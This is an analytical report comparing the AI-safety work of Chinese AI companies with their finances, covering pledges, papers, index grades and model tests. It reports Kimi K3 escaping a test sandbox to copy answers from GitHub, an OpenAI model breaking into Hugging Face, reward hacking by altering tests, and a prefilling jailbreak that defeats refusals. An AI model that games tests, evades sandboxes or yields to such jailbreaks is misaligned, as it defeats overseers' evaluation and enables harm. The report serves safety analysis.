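Zhipu has unusually close links with Tsinghua University. Its founder, Tang Jie, is a professor there. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the model family, ends its author list with six Tsinghua computer scientists, including Tang, Huang Minlie and Wang Hongning.

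Huang and Wang also study AI safety. In December 2024, a little over a year before Zhipu's listing, they published *Agent-SafetyBench* with Zhang, Cui and other colleagues. The benchmark puts AI agents into 349 simulated environments, such as an email account, and gives them 2,000 tasks in which a careless or obedient agent could do harm, for example by leaking private data or acting before it has the information it needs. The researchers tested agents built on 16 models, and none behaved safely more than 60% of the time.

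This is relevant to severe risks because an agent that ignores limits in a simulated office may also ignore them when it has more power. But most of the harms are fairly ordinary, and the benchmark doesn't measure how far a skilled attacker could get with a model's help. Zhipu reports no result on the benchmark in GLM-5.3's model card. It would have been a useful test, because GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in separate tests by Irregular.

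The paper is better evidence of Tsinghua's research than of Zhipu's, just as Ant Group's papers are weak evidence about Alibaba. But Zhipu's connection to the paper is closer, because two of the researchers also helped write the report on Zhipu's own models. So even when Zhipu was short of cash, it had access to people who knew how to test agents for safety, without paying for a whole research group.

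Zhipu's documentation describes one piece of work that resembles alignment research. Models in training often find ways to earn a reward without doing the task, such as altering the test that checks their work. Zhipu built automatic graders without showing them the official solution, then studied the model's attempts so it could find and close shortcuts. Each grader had to accept a correct solution and reject an unfinished or empty one. A model that learns to cheat in training may cheat elsewhere, so this work could make the model more trustworthy. But Zhipu's stated aim was a reliable training signal, and the work mainly made the model better at programming.

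### What the work cost

Zhipu hasn't published the cost of the evaluation. If 20 employees worked on it full-time for two weeks, it would have cost roughly 0.8 million yuan ($110,000) at Zhipu's average pay. The company spent that much on research every hour and a half in the first half of 2026.

Computing power for such tests is cheap too. ExploitGym has 869 tasks. If GLM-5.3 had written text nonstop for six hours on each, at the 115 tokens per second Zhipu assumed, it would have produced about 2.2 billion tokens, which would cost about $9,500 at the public price of $4.40 per million. An agent also has to reread its earlier work, which might multiply the bill several times, but it would still be a small sum for Zhipu, even at the end of 2025.

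Zhipu also didn't lose much by waiting. It sold access to GLM-5.3 throughout the two weeks, while competing hosts couldn't offer the model because they didn't have the weights. Zhipu may even have made some money from the delay, though its shortage of chips limited how many extra customers it could serve.

The search for flaws in other people's software was a much bigger job. Zhipu and its partners found 2,436 flaws, the oldest about 40 years old. Zhipu keeps a public record of them as developers fix them. If an expert needed a day to check each one, which is a guess, the checking would take about ten person-years and cost roughly $1.5 million at Zhipu's average pay, less than one day of its research spending.

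Here the partners mattered for their skills. Besides Tencent's Xuanwu Lab, they included Nankai University and the security companies Venustech and DarkNavy, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). Zhipu had fewer than 1,000 employees and would have struggled to find ten with experience in finding flaws. The partners got early use of a powerful tool and some credit for the results. Neither side seems to have disclosed whether Zhipu paid them.

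The search did little to test whether the model's safeguards would hold. To find out, Zhipu needed people to attack them, as Anthropic's researchers did. A small team could have done that in a few days.

### Before and after the stock listing

Zhipu took some steps on safety before it had much money. It signed an international safety pledge in 2024, when it lost about ten times its revenue, and its Tsinghua colleagues were already publishing safety research. It doesn't seem to have delayed any model for safety reasons in those years, but its models were also weaker then, so there was less reason to.

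The listing on 8 January 2026 didn't lead to an obvious change. In February, the *GLM-5* report presented the model's skill at running a simulated vending-machine business for a year as evidence of good long-term planning. In June, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 without publicly announcing a safety delay. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) later found that GLM-5.2 was better at hacking than any other open-weight model it had tested, and four to seven months behind the leading closed models. So Zhipu already had some reason to hold back a model in June.

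Zhipu made the change in August, a month after the share sale. The timing fits the idea that a lack of money had been limiting its safety work, but other details don't. Its work with outside security teams goes back to GLM-5.2, so it probably began before the share sale. Zhipu could also have afforded a two-week evaluation in June, when it had about 14 months of cash.

Two other things had changed by August. GLM-5.3 was much better at attacking software than GLM-5.2, and Zhipu gave this as the reason for the delay. Fear of such models had grown after an OpenAI model escaped from a test in July and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, so Zhipu had to expect questions about publishing a model with similar skills.

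Zhipu delayed the weights even though its finances were still not secure in the long run. On the day of the launch its shares fell nearly 4%, and Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, said the company remained on a "completely unsustainable commercial footing". If a lack of cash had been the main obstacle to safety work, the July money should have led to more expensive and lasting work, such as a dedicated safety department or a published safety framework. Zhipu does not seem to have announced either by early December.

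## Moonshot and MiniMax: two startups compared

In October 2026 Moonshot removed material about hacking from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, its newest open-weight model, and published a test of the effect. The effect was small and may be partly due to chance. Alibaba filtered Qwen4-Max in a similar way a few weeks later but does not seem to have published such a test. The discussion of MiniMax below covers money and motives and reaches no conclusion about the company's safety record.

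### Where the hacking skill came from

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 12 days before Tencent announced its own filtering for Hy4. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3, released in July, with much more post-training on tasks from hundreds of fields. Moonshot has used similar training since at least July 2025, when the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) described reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments.

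As Moonshot scaled up this training, the model steadily got better at finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it to hack. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the "mid-training" data, which is used after initial training and before the model practises tasks, and to security exercises among the reinforcement-learning tasks. Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the ordinary programming work.

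Zhipu had a similar experience with GLM-5.3, but it had deliberately added exercises in finding flaws. Moonshot's account suggests that training a model to program well can be enough to make it good at hacking, and that the developer may not know until it runs a test.

The filtering also came too late to remove skills that the earlier model, Kimi K3, already had. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 forged certificates, exploited browsers and broke into several connected computers, and that it was especially good at turning partial access into a complete attack. K3.1 Pro presumably started with most of these skills.

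### A difference of perhaps two tasks

Moonshot measured the effect with xdev-bench-hard, an unpublished in-house test described in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026). The tasks reproduce real flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel, the Exim mail server and JavaScriptCore, which runs the code in web pages. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It must write an attack that lets it run any code in an isolated environment, and retrieve a hidden string to prove that the attack worked. It has three attempts, with no strict limit on time or output length.

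Moonshot trained two versions of K3.1 Pro in the same way, except that it removed the security material for only one. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives their scores and those of two other open-weight models. The last column shows how many tasks each model would have solved if the test had 21 tasks.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved out of 21 |
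|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the filtering | 90.5% | 19 |

The number 21 is an inference from the four percentages, which all match whole numbers of tasks out of 21. That would be an odd coincidence if the test were some other small size, but it could have 42 tasks or another multiple of 21.

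If there were 21 tasks, the 9.5-point gap means the model solved two fewer with filtering. That difference is too small to prove much. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear about one time in three even if filtering had no effect. Moonshot said the comparison showed that filtering reduced the model's offensive ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It probably did, since a model usually gets worse at a skill when it has less material to learn from, but 9.5 points is a very rough estimate of the reduction.

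The improvement over Kimi K3 is much too large to be chance. If the results are taken at face value, the filtering removed about a sixth of what the unfiltered version had gained since July. The rest remained, apparently because an attack mostly requires general skill at programming, finding bugs and carrying out long tasks. Tencent and Alibaba would probably get a similar result by leaving attack material out of Hy4 and Qwen4-Max.

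The hint and the prepared tasks make the work easier, so, as Antipov points out, an 81% score doesn't mean that K3.1 Pro could break into eight out of ten programs of an attacker's choice. Kimi K3's results also suggest that the test is fairly easy. K3 ran code of its own choice in a third of Moonshot's tasks, but in none of the ExploitBench tasks that the British and American government institutes gave it in July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). A real attacker, though, may try far more than three times.

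### The rule behind the filtering

Moonshot says it doesn't want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This resembles one line of a safety framework, but it covers only hacking, and the limit depends on what other companies have released.

According to Maier, Moonshot justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Outsiders can't check this, because the comparison relies on Moonshot's own test. Going by the scores in the table, the filtering achieved something more modest, leaving K3.1 Pro slightly behind DeepSeek's open model when it would otherwise have been ahead. If the test has 21 tasks, each of these gaps is a single task.

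The argument for a relative limit is that a model adds little danger if attackers can already use a better one. Moonshot also argues that open models help organisations check their own software, particularly old systems that nobody has reviewed for years. Both points are reasonable, but an attacker who runs an open model privately has no account to suspend, so the model can be more useful to a criminal than a somewhat stronger closed one.

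A relative limit also rises whenever a competitor releases a better model. Britain's AI Security Institute has estimated that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If Moonshot considers a three-month lag enough, its rule would let hacking ability spread faster than it already does. A fixed limit, such as refusing to publish any model that can break into a well-defended company network without help, would eventually force Moonshot to keep a model closed.

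AsiaOne's and Maier's accounts don't name anyone who decided how much material to remove, or say what score would have stopped the release.

### What someone can do with the weights

Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that they were available on Hugging Face, so Moonshot met the deadline or missed it by about a day.

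The model's size offers some protection. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and even compressed to half a byte each, they would fill the memory of about 18 Nvidia H100 chips. Few people own that much hardware, but a criminal group could rent it. Huawei has also made the model run on Huawei chips, so users don't depend on Nvidia.

Someone with the weights could try to train the missing skill back in. Antipov notes that nobody knows how hard this would be, and that Moonshot has offered no independent evidence that its method lasts. But undoing the filtering would only bring the model back to about 90% on Moonshot's test, and an attacker may be satisfied with 81%. The greater danger is that a well-funded group trains the model specifically on attacks and makes it much better at them than the unfiltered version.

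Retraining may not even be necessary to get around the model's refusals. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 9 November 2026) reports tests by FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit. The model complied with only 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the testers wrote the beginning of its answer, using the same short text each time, it gave harmful help with up to 99.4% of the requests.

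This is the prefilling attack that ByteDance's Seed laboratory had studied a year earlier. Moonshot could defend against it on its own service by preventing users from writing the start of an answer, but not when other people run the model on their own computers.

That makes filtering the training data more important for a downloaded model. Moonshot partly did this for hacking. Launch accounts don't describe any similar filtering for chemistry or biology, where a few lines of text got past the refusals. But Struppek and colleagues' headline results, like Seed's and Tencent's jailbreak tests, measure how often the model complies, not how useful its instructions would be.

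No outside group seems to have repeated Moonshot's comparison. Anyone can now test the released version, but only Moonshot has the unfiltered one.

### Kimi K3 and the answers on GitHub

Kimi K3 had also raised a safety question beyond its hacking skill. In early August, the American company Frontier Security reported that the model had got out of its sandbox during a hacking test that used an environment from Britain's AI Security Institute. *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, explains what happened.

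The sandbox blocked most of the internet but allowed a few sites that the test computer needed for software packages, including GitHub, where programmers share code. Kimi K3 checked which sites it could reach, downloaded the official code for the test from GitHub and read the answers in it.

Frontier Security concluded that Moonshot's model had insufficient controls, as The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reported. The British institute disagreed and blamed the test's setup. The institute has a point, because the model used an ordinary command on a connection that the testers had left open, and it didn't attack anyone. But a model that looks for the answers instead of solving the problem might take other shortcuts in a customer's systems. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have also got out of test environments, so the problem isn't limited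 to Chinese models.

Moonshot declined to comment to the newspaper. Tencent was more open after its own agents misbehaved in October. Moonshot's filtering doesn't address this kind of behaviour, because copying answers from a public website requires no knowledge of hacking.

### A delay that was probably routine

In October, about 12 days passed between the launch of K3.1 Pro and the release of its weights, similar to the two-week delay for GLM-5.3. This gap is poor evidence of extra safety testing, because it was only about a day longer than the one Moonshot had planned for Kimi K3, which launched on 16 July with the weights due by 27 July. For that earlier release, Moonshot AI said in *Kimi K3* (2026) that it was working out technical details with the businesses and programmers who would run the model.

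The gap before a model's weights are released can still be useful to outsiders. The British and American institutes assessed Kimi K3 in July, before the planned release of its weights. They found it well behind the latest leading models at hacking, although The Decoder reported that its safeguards did not block offensive work. If the results had been alarming, Moonshot could still have kept the weights private, which would have been impossible a few weeks later.

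### What the comparison cost

Comparing two versions of a model is much more expensive than testing a finished model. Moonshot had to run at least part of K3.1 Pro's training twice, on chips it could have used for customers or for its next model. Three months earlier, it had stopped accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough chips.

Moonshot's comparison is direct evidence against the claim that a chip shortage prevents Chinese startups from running safety experiments that need a lot of compute. It doesn't prove the shortage has no effect, because Moonshot may have rejected other experiments. The unfiltered version may also have been an ordinary training run that the company later decided not to release, in which case the comparison took little extra compute.

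Moonshot hasn't disclosed what the additional training cost. If it was $10 million (a guess, for illustration), that would be about 0.3% of the money Moonshot raised in July. A startup with a year of cash left might well have refused to spend that much, so the experiment fits the idea that money helps. But Moonshot already had the July money, or was about to get it, when it released Kimi K3. The model changed more between July and October. K3 had solved a third of the tasks on Moonshot's test, while the unfiltered K3.1 Pro solved nine tenths, more than DeepSeek's open model, so Moonshot had much less reason to filter a model with K3's score.

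Public fear of AI-assisted hacking had also grown, and China had proposed export controls on some hacking tools the week before the launch. The proposal probably came too late to cause the filtering, because Moonshot must have started the affected stages of training earlier.

### MiniMax's means and motives

By the end of July, Moonshot had perhaps twice as much cash as MiniMax, but either company could have spent $10 million on a comparison like this one without endangering its future.

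MiniMax might have found it harder to spare people, because the engineers who know how to filter training data are also the ones it needs to build its next model. But a few of them could do the filtering, since software can sort most of the data once they decide what to remove.

This evidence doesn't show whether MiniMax has done such work, and Moonshot's experiment doesn't show that MiniMax does less. Finding out would require examining MiniMax's model reports, research papers and safety staff, as well as any safety spending disclosed in its prospectus and annual report.

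The two companies may focus on different kinds of safety work because their products carry different risks. MiniMax sells video generation as well as language models. A video model can produce fake footage of a real person or illegal sexual images, which is mostly a content-safety problem, but it can't write an attack on the Linux kernel. Moonshot promotes K3.1 Pro for long programming jobs, which require many of the skills an attacker needs. MiniMax could therefore spend the same share of its budget on safety as Moonshot and do less frontier-safety work.

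MiniMax's language models still need their own tests, and basic ones cost little. If a MiniMax model were nearly as capable as K3.1 Pro, the company would face the same choice as Moonshot about what to remove before publishing the weights.

Moonshot also had a particular reason to show restraint. In July the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, and Michael Kratsios, the American president's science adviser, accused it of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Moonshot was looking for foreign customers and investors at the time, and a reputation for publishing dangerous models would have made both harder to find.

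Moonshot and MiniMax are both startups that depend on investors, so the gap between giants and startups can't explain any difference in their safety work. Moonshot's larger cash reserves would be a weak explanation, because both companies could afford the work. The skills each company trains into its models, and how close those models come to the best models in hacking ability, seem more likely to matter.

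## Pledges, papers, grades and model tests across the seven companies

Zhipu and MiniMax have signed the main international pledge on frontier-AI safety, but none of the four giants has. Zhipu also scored slightly higher than Alibaba in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, although it was short of cash at the time. The giants lead in a small count of research papers, mainly because of their work on content safety and software security. All of this evidence is thin, because signing a pledge takes almost no effort, the index grades only two of the seven companies, and the state institute that tests Chinese models publishes most of its results without naming the model.

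### Who signed which pledge

Sixteen AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the UK government, they promised not to develop or release a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them, although the organisers had approached others before the summit (Singer, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, 2025).

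MiniMax joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 7 February 2025, along with another Chinese startup, 01.ai, and two American companies, according to MLex (2025). The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows no changes to the list of signatories since then, so Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Moonshot are not signatories.

Both startups were making heavy losses when they signed, so a lack of money didn't stop them from making the promise, though keeping it would cost money.

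The signatories also promised to publish safety frameworks, so the pledge is fairly easy to check. Zhipu signed and Alibaba never did, but neither appears to have published a framework, so signing has made no visible difference on this point. MiniMax made the same promise, and a published framework would be much better evidence of its safety work than its signature.

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies signed China's own version of the Seoul pledge, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. They promised to attack their own models in search of severe threats, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal safety structures. Singer counts 16 of the 17 as new to this kind of promise, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company that had already made one, so Zhipu must have signed. This reasoning can't show whether the other six companies signed,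 so the comparison at the end of this section uses only the Seoul pledge.

The two texts are similar and share some identical wording. The main difference is that the Seoul pledge centres on red lines, meaning risks that a company decides in advance not to accept, and on what it will do if a model reaches them. The Chinese pledge has more on protecting data and critical infrastructure, and a specific line on safety measures for open-source models. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show its support for AI. A company could probably keep the Chinese pledge without deciding which capability would make it cancel a release.

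The government's role also makes a signature harder to interpret. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which announced the pledge, belongs to the industry ministry, which also guides the industry alliance that led the effort. Earlier work by that alliance became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company might therefore sign because it expects the promises to become law or wants to please the ministry, regardless of its own priorities or wealth.

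### Counting research papers

Chinese research on frontier safety has grown quickly. *The State of AI Safety in China* found an average of nearly 15 technical papers a month in the six months before its publication in May 2024. Concordia AI's 2026 edition counted around 36 in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

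Universities did much of this work. Of the 28 research groups that Concordia AI considers most important, 20 are at universities, so at most eight are at companies. Shanghai AI Lab, a government-backed institute, helped write about one paper in ten.

These figures are national totals and don't rank companies. Still, a good deal of publishable safety research evidently doesn't need a rich company's resources, because university departments produce it with far smaller budgets than Alibaba's or Tencent's. Some of these groups do work with rich companies, as Tsinghua University did with Tencent on *The Missing Half*, and may use their chips.

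The small count below shows how much each company's total depends on the counting rules. It covers papers dated from December 2024 to November 2026 and gives a company full credit if at least one author worked there. It excludes launch reports for general-purpose models, web pages and blog posts. It includes only papers already described in the accounts of the individual companies, so a zero doesn't mean that a company has published nothing. MiniMax is missing because its papers have not been examined.

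| Company | Papers on any kind of AI safety | Papers that bear on severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 2 | 0 |
| Tencent | 2 | 1 |
| ByteDance | 1 | 1 |
| Zhipu | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Baidu | 0 | 0 |
| Moonshot | 0 | 0 |

Alibaba is joint first in one column but has no papers in the column for severe risks, because its Qwen3Guard report is mostly about content safety and *Oyster-I* is about helping vulnerable users. The severe-risk column also leaves out Tencent's paper on AI-Infra-Guard, which is mainly about software security. It includes ByteDance's *Any-Depth Alignment*, although that paper is only partly about severe risks.

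*Agent-SafetyBench* is by Tsinghua researchers with links to Zhipu. It counts as a Zhipu paper only on a generous reading of the rule, and without it Zhipu has none.

Excluding blog posts affects Moonshot most. It compared versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with and without security material, which is more informative about severe risks than most of the papers in the table. The comparison doesn't count because Moonshot published it in a blog post. Tencent's tests of whether Hy4 helps with hacking and biology don't count either. Papers are a reasonable measure of research, but they miss much of what a company does to make a particular model safer.

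### How company size can reverse a ranking

Alibaba has more than a hundred times as many employees as Zhipu, so someone comparing the two has to decide whether to adjust for size. In the example below, which uses the first column of the paper count and credits Zhipu with *Agent-SafetyBench*, Alibaba has two papers and Zhipu has one.

Alibaba doesn't seem to publish how many of its employees work on AI, so the table uses two guesses. For Zhipu, it uses all 981 permanent employees. The research spending figures are about 57 billion yuan for Alibaba in the year to March 2025 and 2.2 billion for Zhipu in 2024.

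| How the papers are counted | Alibaba | Zhipu | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per company | 2 | 1 | Alibaba |
| Per 1,000 AI employees, if Alibaba has 1,500 | 1.3 | 1.0 | Alibaba |
| Per 1,000 AI employees, if Alibaba has 5,000 | 0.4 | 1.0 | Zhipu |
| Per billion yuan of research spending | 0.04 | 0.45 | Zhipu |

Alibaba leads per AI employee only if it has fewer than 1,962 AI employees, twice Zhipu's workforce. Zhipu leads about thirteenfold on the last line, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because Alibaba's research budget also covers its online shops and cloud business. If less than about 8% of that budget went to AI, Alibaba would lead. Without credit for the Tsinghua paper, Zhipu comes last on every line.

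Safety output per yuan is the best guide to what share of its resources a company devotes to safety, and so to whether money is what holds it back. Total output matters more to people a model might harm, because a model that can help with a cyberattack is just as dangerous when it comes from a small company. A small company also needs to test each flagship model as fully as a large one does, so adjusting for size can make it look good when it has done too little.

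### How reviewers graded Zhipu and Alibaba

The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes its index about twice a year. Its staff collect public documents and send each company a survey. A panel of outside experts then grades the companies in six areas, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0). The experts decide how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average of the six area scores.

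Zhipu fell from 1.12 in December 2025 to 0.88 in July 2026, and Alibaba from 0.98 to 0.87. DeepSeek, the only other Chinese company in the index, fell from 1.02 to 0.47. The Future of Life Institute gave these grades in December and the Future of Life Institute gave the later ones in July:

| Area | Zhipu, Dec 2025 | Zhipu, July 2026 | Alibaba, Dec 2025 | Alibaba, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
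| Risk assessment | D+ | F | D | F |
| Current harms | D | C− | D+ | C− |
| Safety frameworks | D− | D− | F | D− |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D | F | D+ | D− |
| Information sharing | C− | D | D+ | D |

In July, Alibaba and Zhipu had the same grade in five areas and Alibaba had the better grade in the sixth, yet Zhipu's overall score was 0.01 points higher. This is possible because each letter grade covers a range of scores. An F, for example, is any score below 0.7.

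A difference of 0.01 is too small to mean anything. If one of four reviewers grading an area changed a D to a D+, the company's overall score would rise by about 0.0125. The December gap of 0.14 was larger, but still small on a scale that goes up to 4.3.

Both companies' grades fell most in risk assessment, which includes dangerous-capability evaluations. This may reflect stricter reviewing rather than less testing, since Anthropic and OpenAI also fell in this area, from B to C+. Two reviewers had also left the panel and one had joined.

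Zhipu and Alibaba both improved in current harms, an area that covers safety benchmark scores, privacy and watermarks on AI-made content. The institute added two indicators to this area in July, on serious incidents and military use, so the two editions are not fully comparable. Current harms is the area furthest from frontier safety, and it is where both companies did best. Without it, both would have scored roughly 0.65 to 0.72 in July, on the border of an F.

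The reviewers' comments are more informative than the scores. In December they credited Zhipu with letting outside evaluators publish their results uncensored and being willing to defer to outside authorities in an emergency. In July they described it as more open than its Chinese peers, with some safety research built into its products, some ability to respond to incidents, and some protection against threats from models used inside the company. They also found no clear governance structure or channel for whistleblowers.

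In December they credited Alibaba with less, mainly its contribution to China's binding watermarking standards. In July they noted that its models had done better on safety benchmarks than they expected.

The Future of Life Institute concluded in July that both grades largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership. The same rules apply to ByteDance and MiniMax, so the part of a grade due to regulation can't distinguish richer companies from poorer ones. But DeepSeek scored only 0.47 under those rules, so a company's own choices, or at least what it discloses, must also matter.

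Some of the indicators also overlap with measures already discussed. The ten indicators for information sharing include signing the Seoul pledge and answering the institute's survey, both of which Zhipu has done and Alibaba has not. Zhipu therefore gets some credit for easy steps that require no safety research, and without that credit Alibaba might well have been slightly ahead in July.

The institute stopped collecting evidence for these two editions of the index on 8 November 2025 and 3 June 2026, before Zhipu's $4 billion share sale in July. Zhipu therefore did roughly as well as Alibaba when it had about a year of cash and Alibaba had tens of billions of dollars. If money were enough to produce safety work, Alibaba should have been clearly ahead.

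But this compares only two companies. The institute doesn't grade ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot or MiniMax. It chooses mainly developers that rank near the top of Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and used the 11 April 2026 leaderboard for the July edition. The index also depends heavily on what companies publish, and the institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell a company that does little safety work from one that discloses little.

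### Tests of released models

SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 model releases and counted what developers themselves disclosed. Besides the 31 releases with a safety result for a specific model, it found 813 with no safety disclosure at all, according to China Economic Review. The remaining 13 must have had some safety information but no result that SemiAnalysis could match to a particular model. These totals combine nine companies, so they don't show whether the giants disclose more than the startups.

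Tests by outsiders may be better evidence because they don't depend on a developer's willingness to publish. CAICT has run the most regular ones in China. In late 2024, for example, it tested seven language models and nine that also handle images or other media, using attacks such as hidden instructions, according to ChinAI. By contrast, SuperCLUE-Safety, another Chinese safety benchmark, had gone about a year and a half without a new model.

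In July 2025 CAICT tested 15 models that write code and sorted them into four levels of risk: nine of Alibaba's Qwen models, four of Zhipu's GLM models and two from DeepSeek. Jeffrey Ding later found these tests and corrected, in ChinAI, the impression that CAICT's benchmark had narrowed to hallucination.

| CAICT's risk level | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
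| High | 2 |

AI Safety in China reports that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. Because the tests covered this risk, they count as frontier-safety testing. They could have allowed a direct comparison between a giant and a startup, but CAICT kept most of the results anonymous.

Only four models in total were in the two lower-risk groups, so at least five of the nine Qwen models must have been medium or high risk. Anywhere from none to all four of the GLM models could have been medium or high risk. Zhipu's models may therefore have been much safer than Alibaba's, or somewhat less safe.

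Size distorts this measure too, because CAICT tested more of Alibaba's Qwen models than GLM models. Even if risk had nothing to do with who made a model, the chance that at least one of the two high-risk models was a Qwen model would be 86%, compared with 48% for GLM. Counting each company's bad results would therefore penalise Alibaba for having so many models in the test. The share of a company's models with bad results would be a fairer measure, and CAICT could publish it without identifying any single model.

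CAICT invited companies to register their models for its 2026 tests. It planned to run the tests in June and July, publicise the results and issue certificates. Publicity would make the tests more useful, but a company that expects a bad result can choose not to register. Which models are certified might therefore depend more on which companies wanted a certificate than on which models were safest.

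The state's tests also cover much more than severe risks. When CAICT and Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1 model together, they found sensitive categories of content in 6% of its reasoning and called this a new kind of content-security risk. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities began building another safety benchmark in July 2026, for problems such as data leaks and hallucination. A good result on tests like these would be weak evidence that a model can't help with a biological weapon.

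Concordia AI runs a more relevant independent programme, the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control was stagnating. It launched a new version of the platform on 19 July, and in August it said that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

The August result could have occurred without developers becoming more careless. A more capable model can do more harm with the same safeguards, and the new version of the platform may account for part of the rise. The findings are trends across many models, so they don't show whether Alibaba's models are safer than Moonshot's. The improvement against misuse does fit what several of the seven companies did later in the year, when they removed attack material from training data or added safety training.

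### The measures beside wealth

The table below lists the companies by profit or loss in 2024, in billions of US dollars. Alibaba's figure is for the year to March 2025, and ByteDance's is an estimate. Moonshot doesn't publish its losses and appears between the giants and the two startups that publish theirs. A dash means a measure doesn't cover the company. The papers column uses the broader of the two counts.

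If richer companies did more safety work, the entries should generally get better towards the top. The papers loosely fit that pattern. The four giants have five, while Zhipu and Moonshot have at most one between them, but the gap narrows to two against one when only work on severe risks is counted. The Seoul pledge shows the opposite pattern. Of the seven companies, only Alibaba and Zhipu have an index score, and only their models were included in CAICT's July 2025 tests.

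| Company | Profit or loss | Seoul pledge | Safety papers | Index score, Dec 2025 and July 2026 | Models in CAICT's July 2025 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 33.0 | No | 1 | – | – |
| Tencent | 27.0 | No | 2 | – | – |
| Alibaba | 17.4 | No | 2 | 0.98, 0.87 | 9 |
| Baidu | 3.3 | No | 0 | – | – |
| Moonshot | – | No | 0 | – | – |
| Zhipu | −0.4 | Yes | 0 or 1 | 1.12, 0.88 | 4 |
| MiniMax | −0.5 | Yes | – | – | – |

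## What else could explain the differences

Seven companies are too few to prove much about whether wealth leads to more safety work. Even if all four giants ranked above all three startups in how much frontier-safety work they do, the strongest possible ranking for the money explanation, the pattern could still be luck.

The three startups can occupy three of the seven places in 35 ways (7 × 6 × 5, divided by 3 × 2 × 1), and only one of these puts them in the bottom three. If wealth made no difference, all 35 would be equally likely, so the probability of that result would be 1/35, or about 0.029. Researchers call this probability a p-value, and many treat a result as notable if it is below 0.05.

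But the p-value of 0.029 applies only if the prediction, made in advance, was that the richer companies would do more (a one-sided test). If the startups taking the top three places would have been just as notable, that pattern has to be counted too (a two-sided test). The p-value is then 2/35, or 0.057, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05.

If the best startup ranked above the weakest giant, the result would be weaker still, and even the one-sided p-value would be 0.057. MiniMax's safety record has not been examined, and with only the other six companies, the lowest possible one-sided p-value is 1/15, or 0.067. Patterns in the opposite direction are no more convincing. Zhipu and MiniMax are the only two of the seven that signed the Seoul pledge, but two companies picked at random would both be startups one time in seven.

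These calculations also treat the companies as independent, but Alibaba and Tencent own stakes in all three startups, and a large shareholder can pass on advice or worries about safety. Two companies that act alike may therefore provide less evidence than two independent companies would.

### Five steps in three months

Looking at when each company acted and what it did is more informative. The timeline shows the main safety steps alongside changes in the companies' finances and outside events.

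| Date | Companies' money | Safety steps | Outside events |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Zhipu is losing about ten times its revenue | Zhipu signs the Seoul pledge | – |
| February 2025 | MiniMax is making heavy losses | MiniMax signs the Seoul pledge | – |
| Autumn 2025 | Alibaba's free cash flow is negative | Alibaba releases its Qwen3Guard filters | – |
| January 2026 | Zhipu and MiniMax list in Hong Kong | – | – |
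| May 2026 | Moonshot raises over $2 billion | – | The US approves some chip sales to Chinese companies |
| June 2026 | – | – | Chinese officials are discussing limits on foreign access to the best models |
| July 2026 | Zhipu raises $4 billion, Moonshot $3.5 billion and MiniMax $2 billion | – | Xi Jinping mentions loss of control over AI; an OpenAI model breaks into Hugging Face |
| 14 August 2026 | – | Zhipu delays the weights of GLM-5.3 | – |
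| 14 September 2026 | – | – | China publishes the third version of its AI safety framework |
| 13 October 2026 | – | News of ByteDance's alignment department comes out | – |
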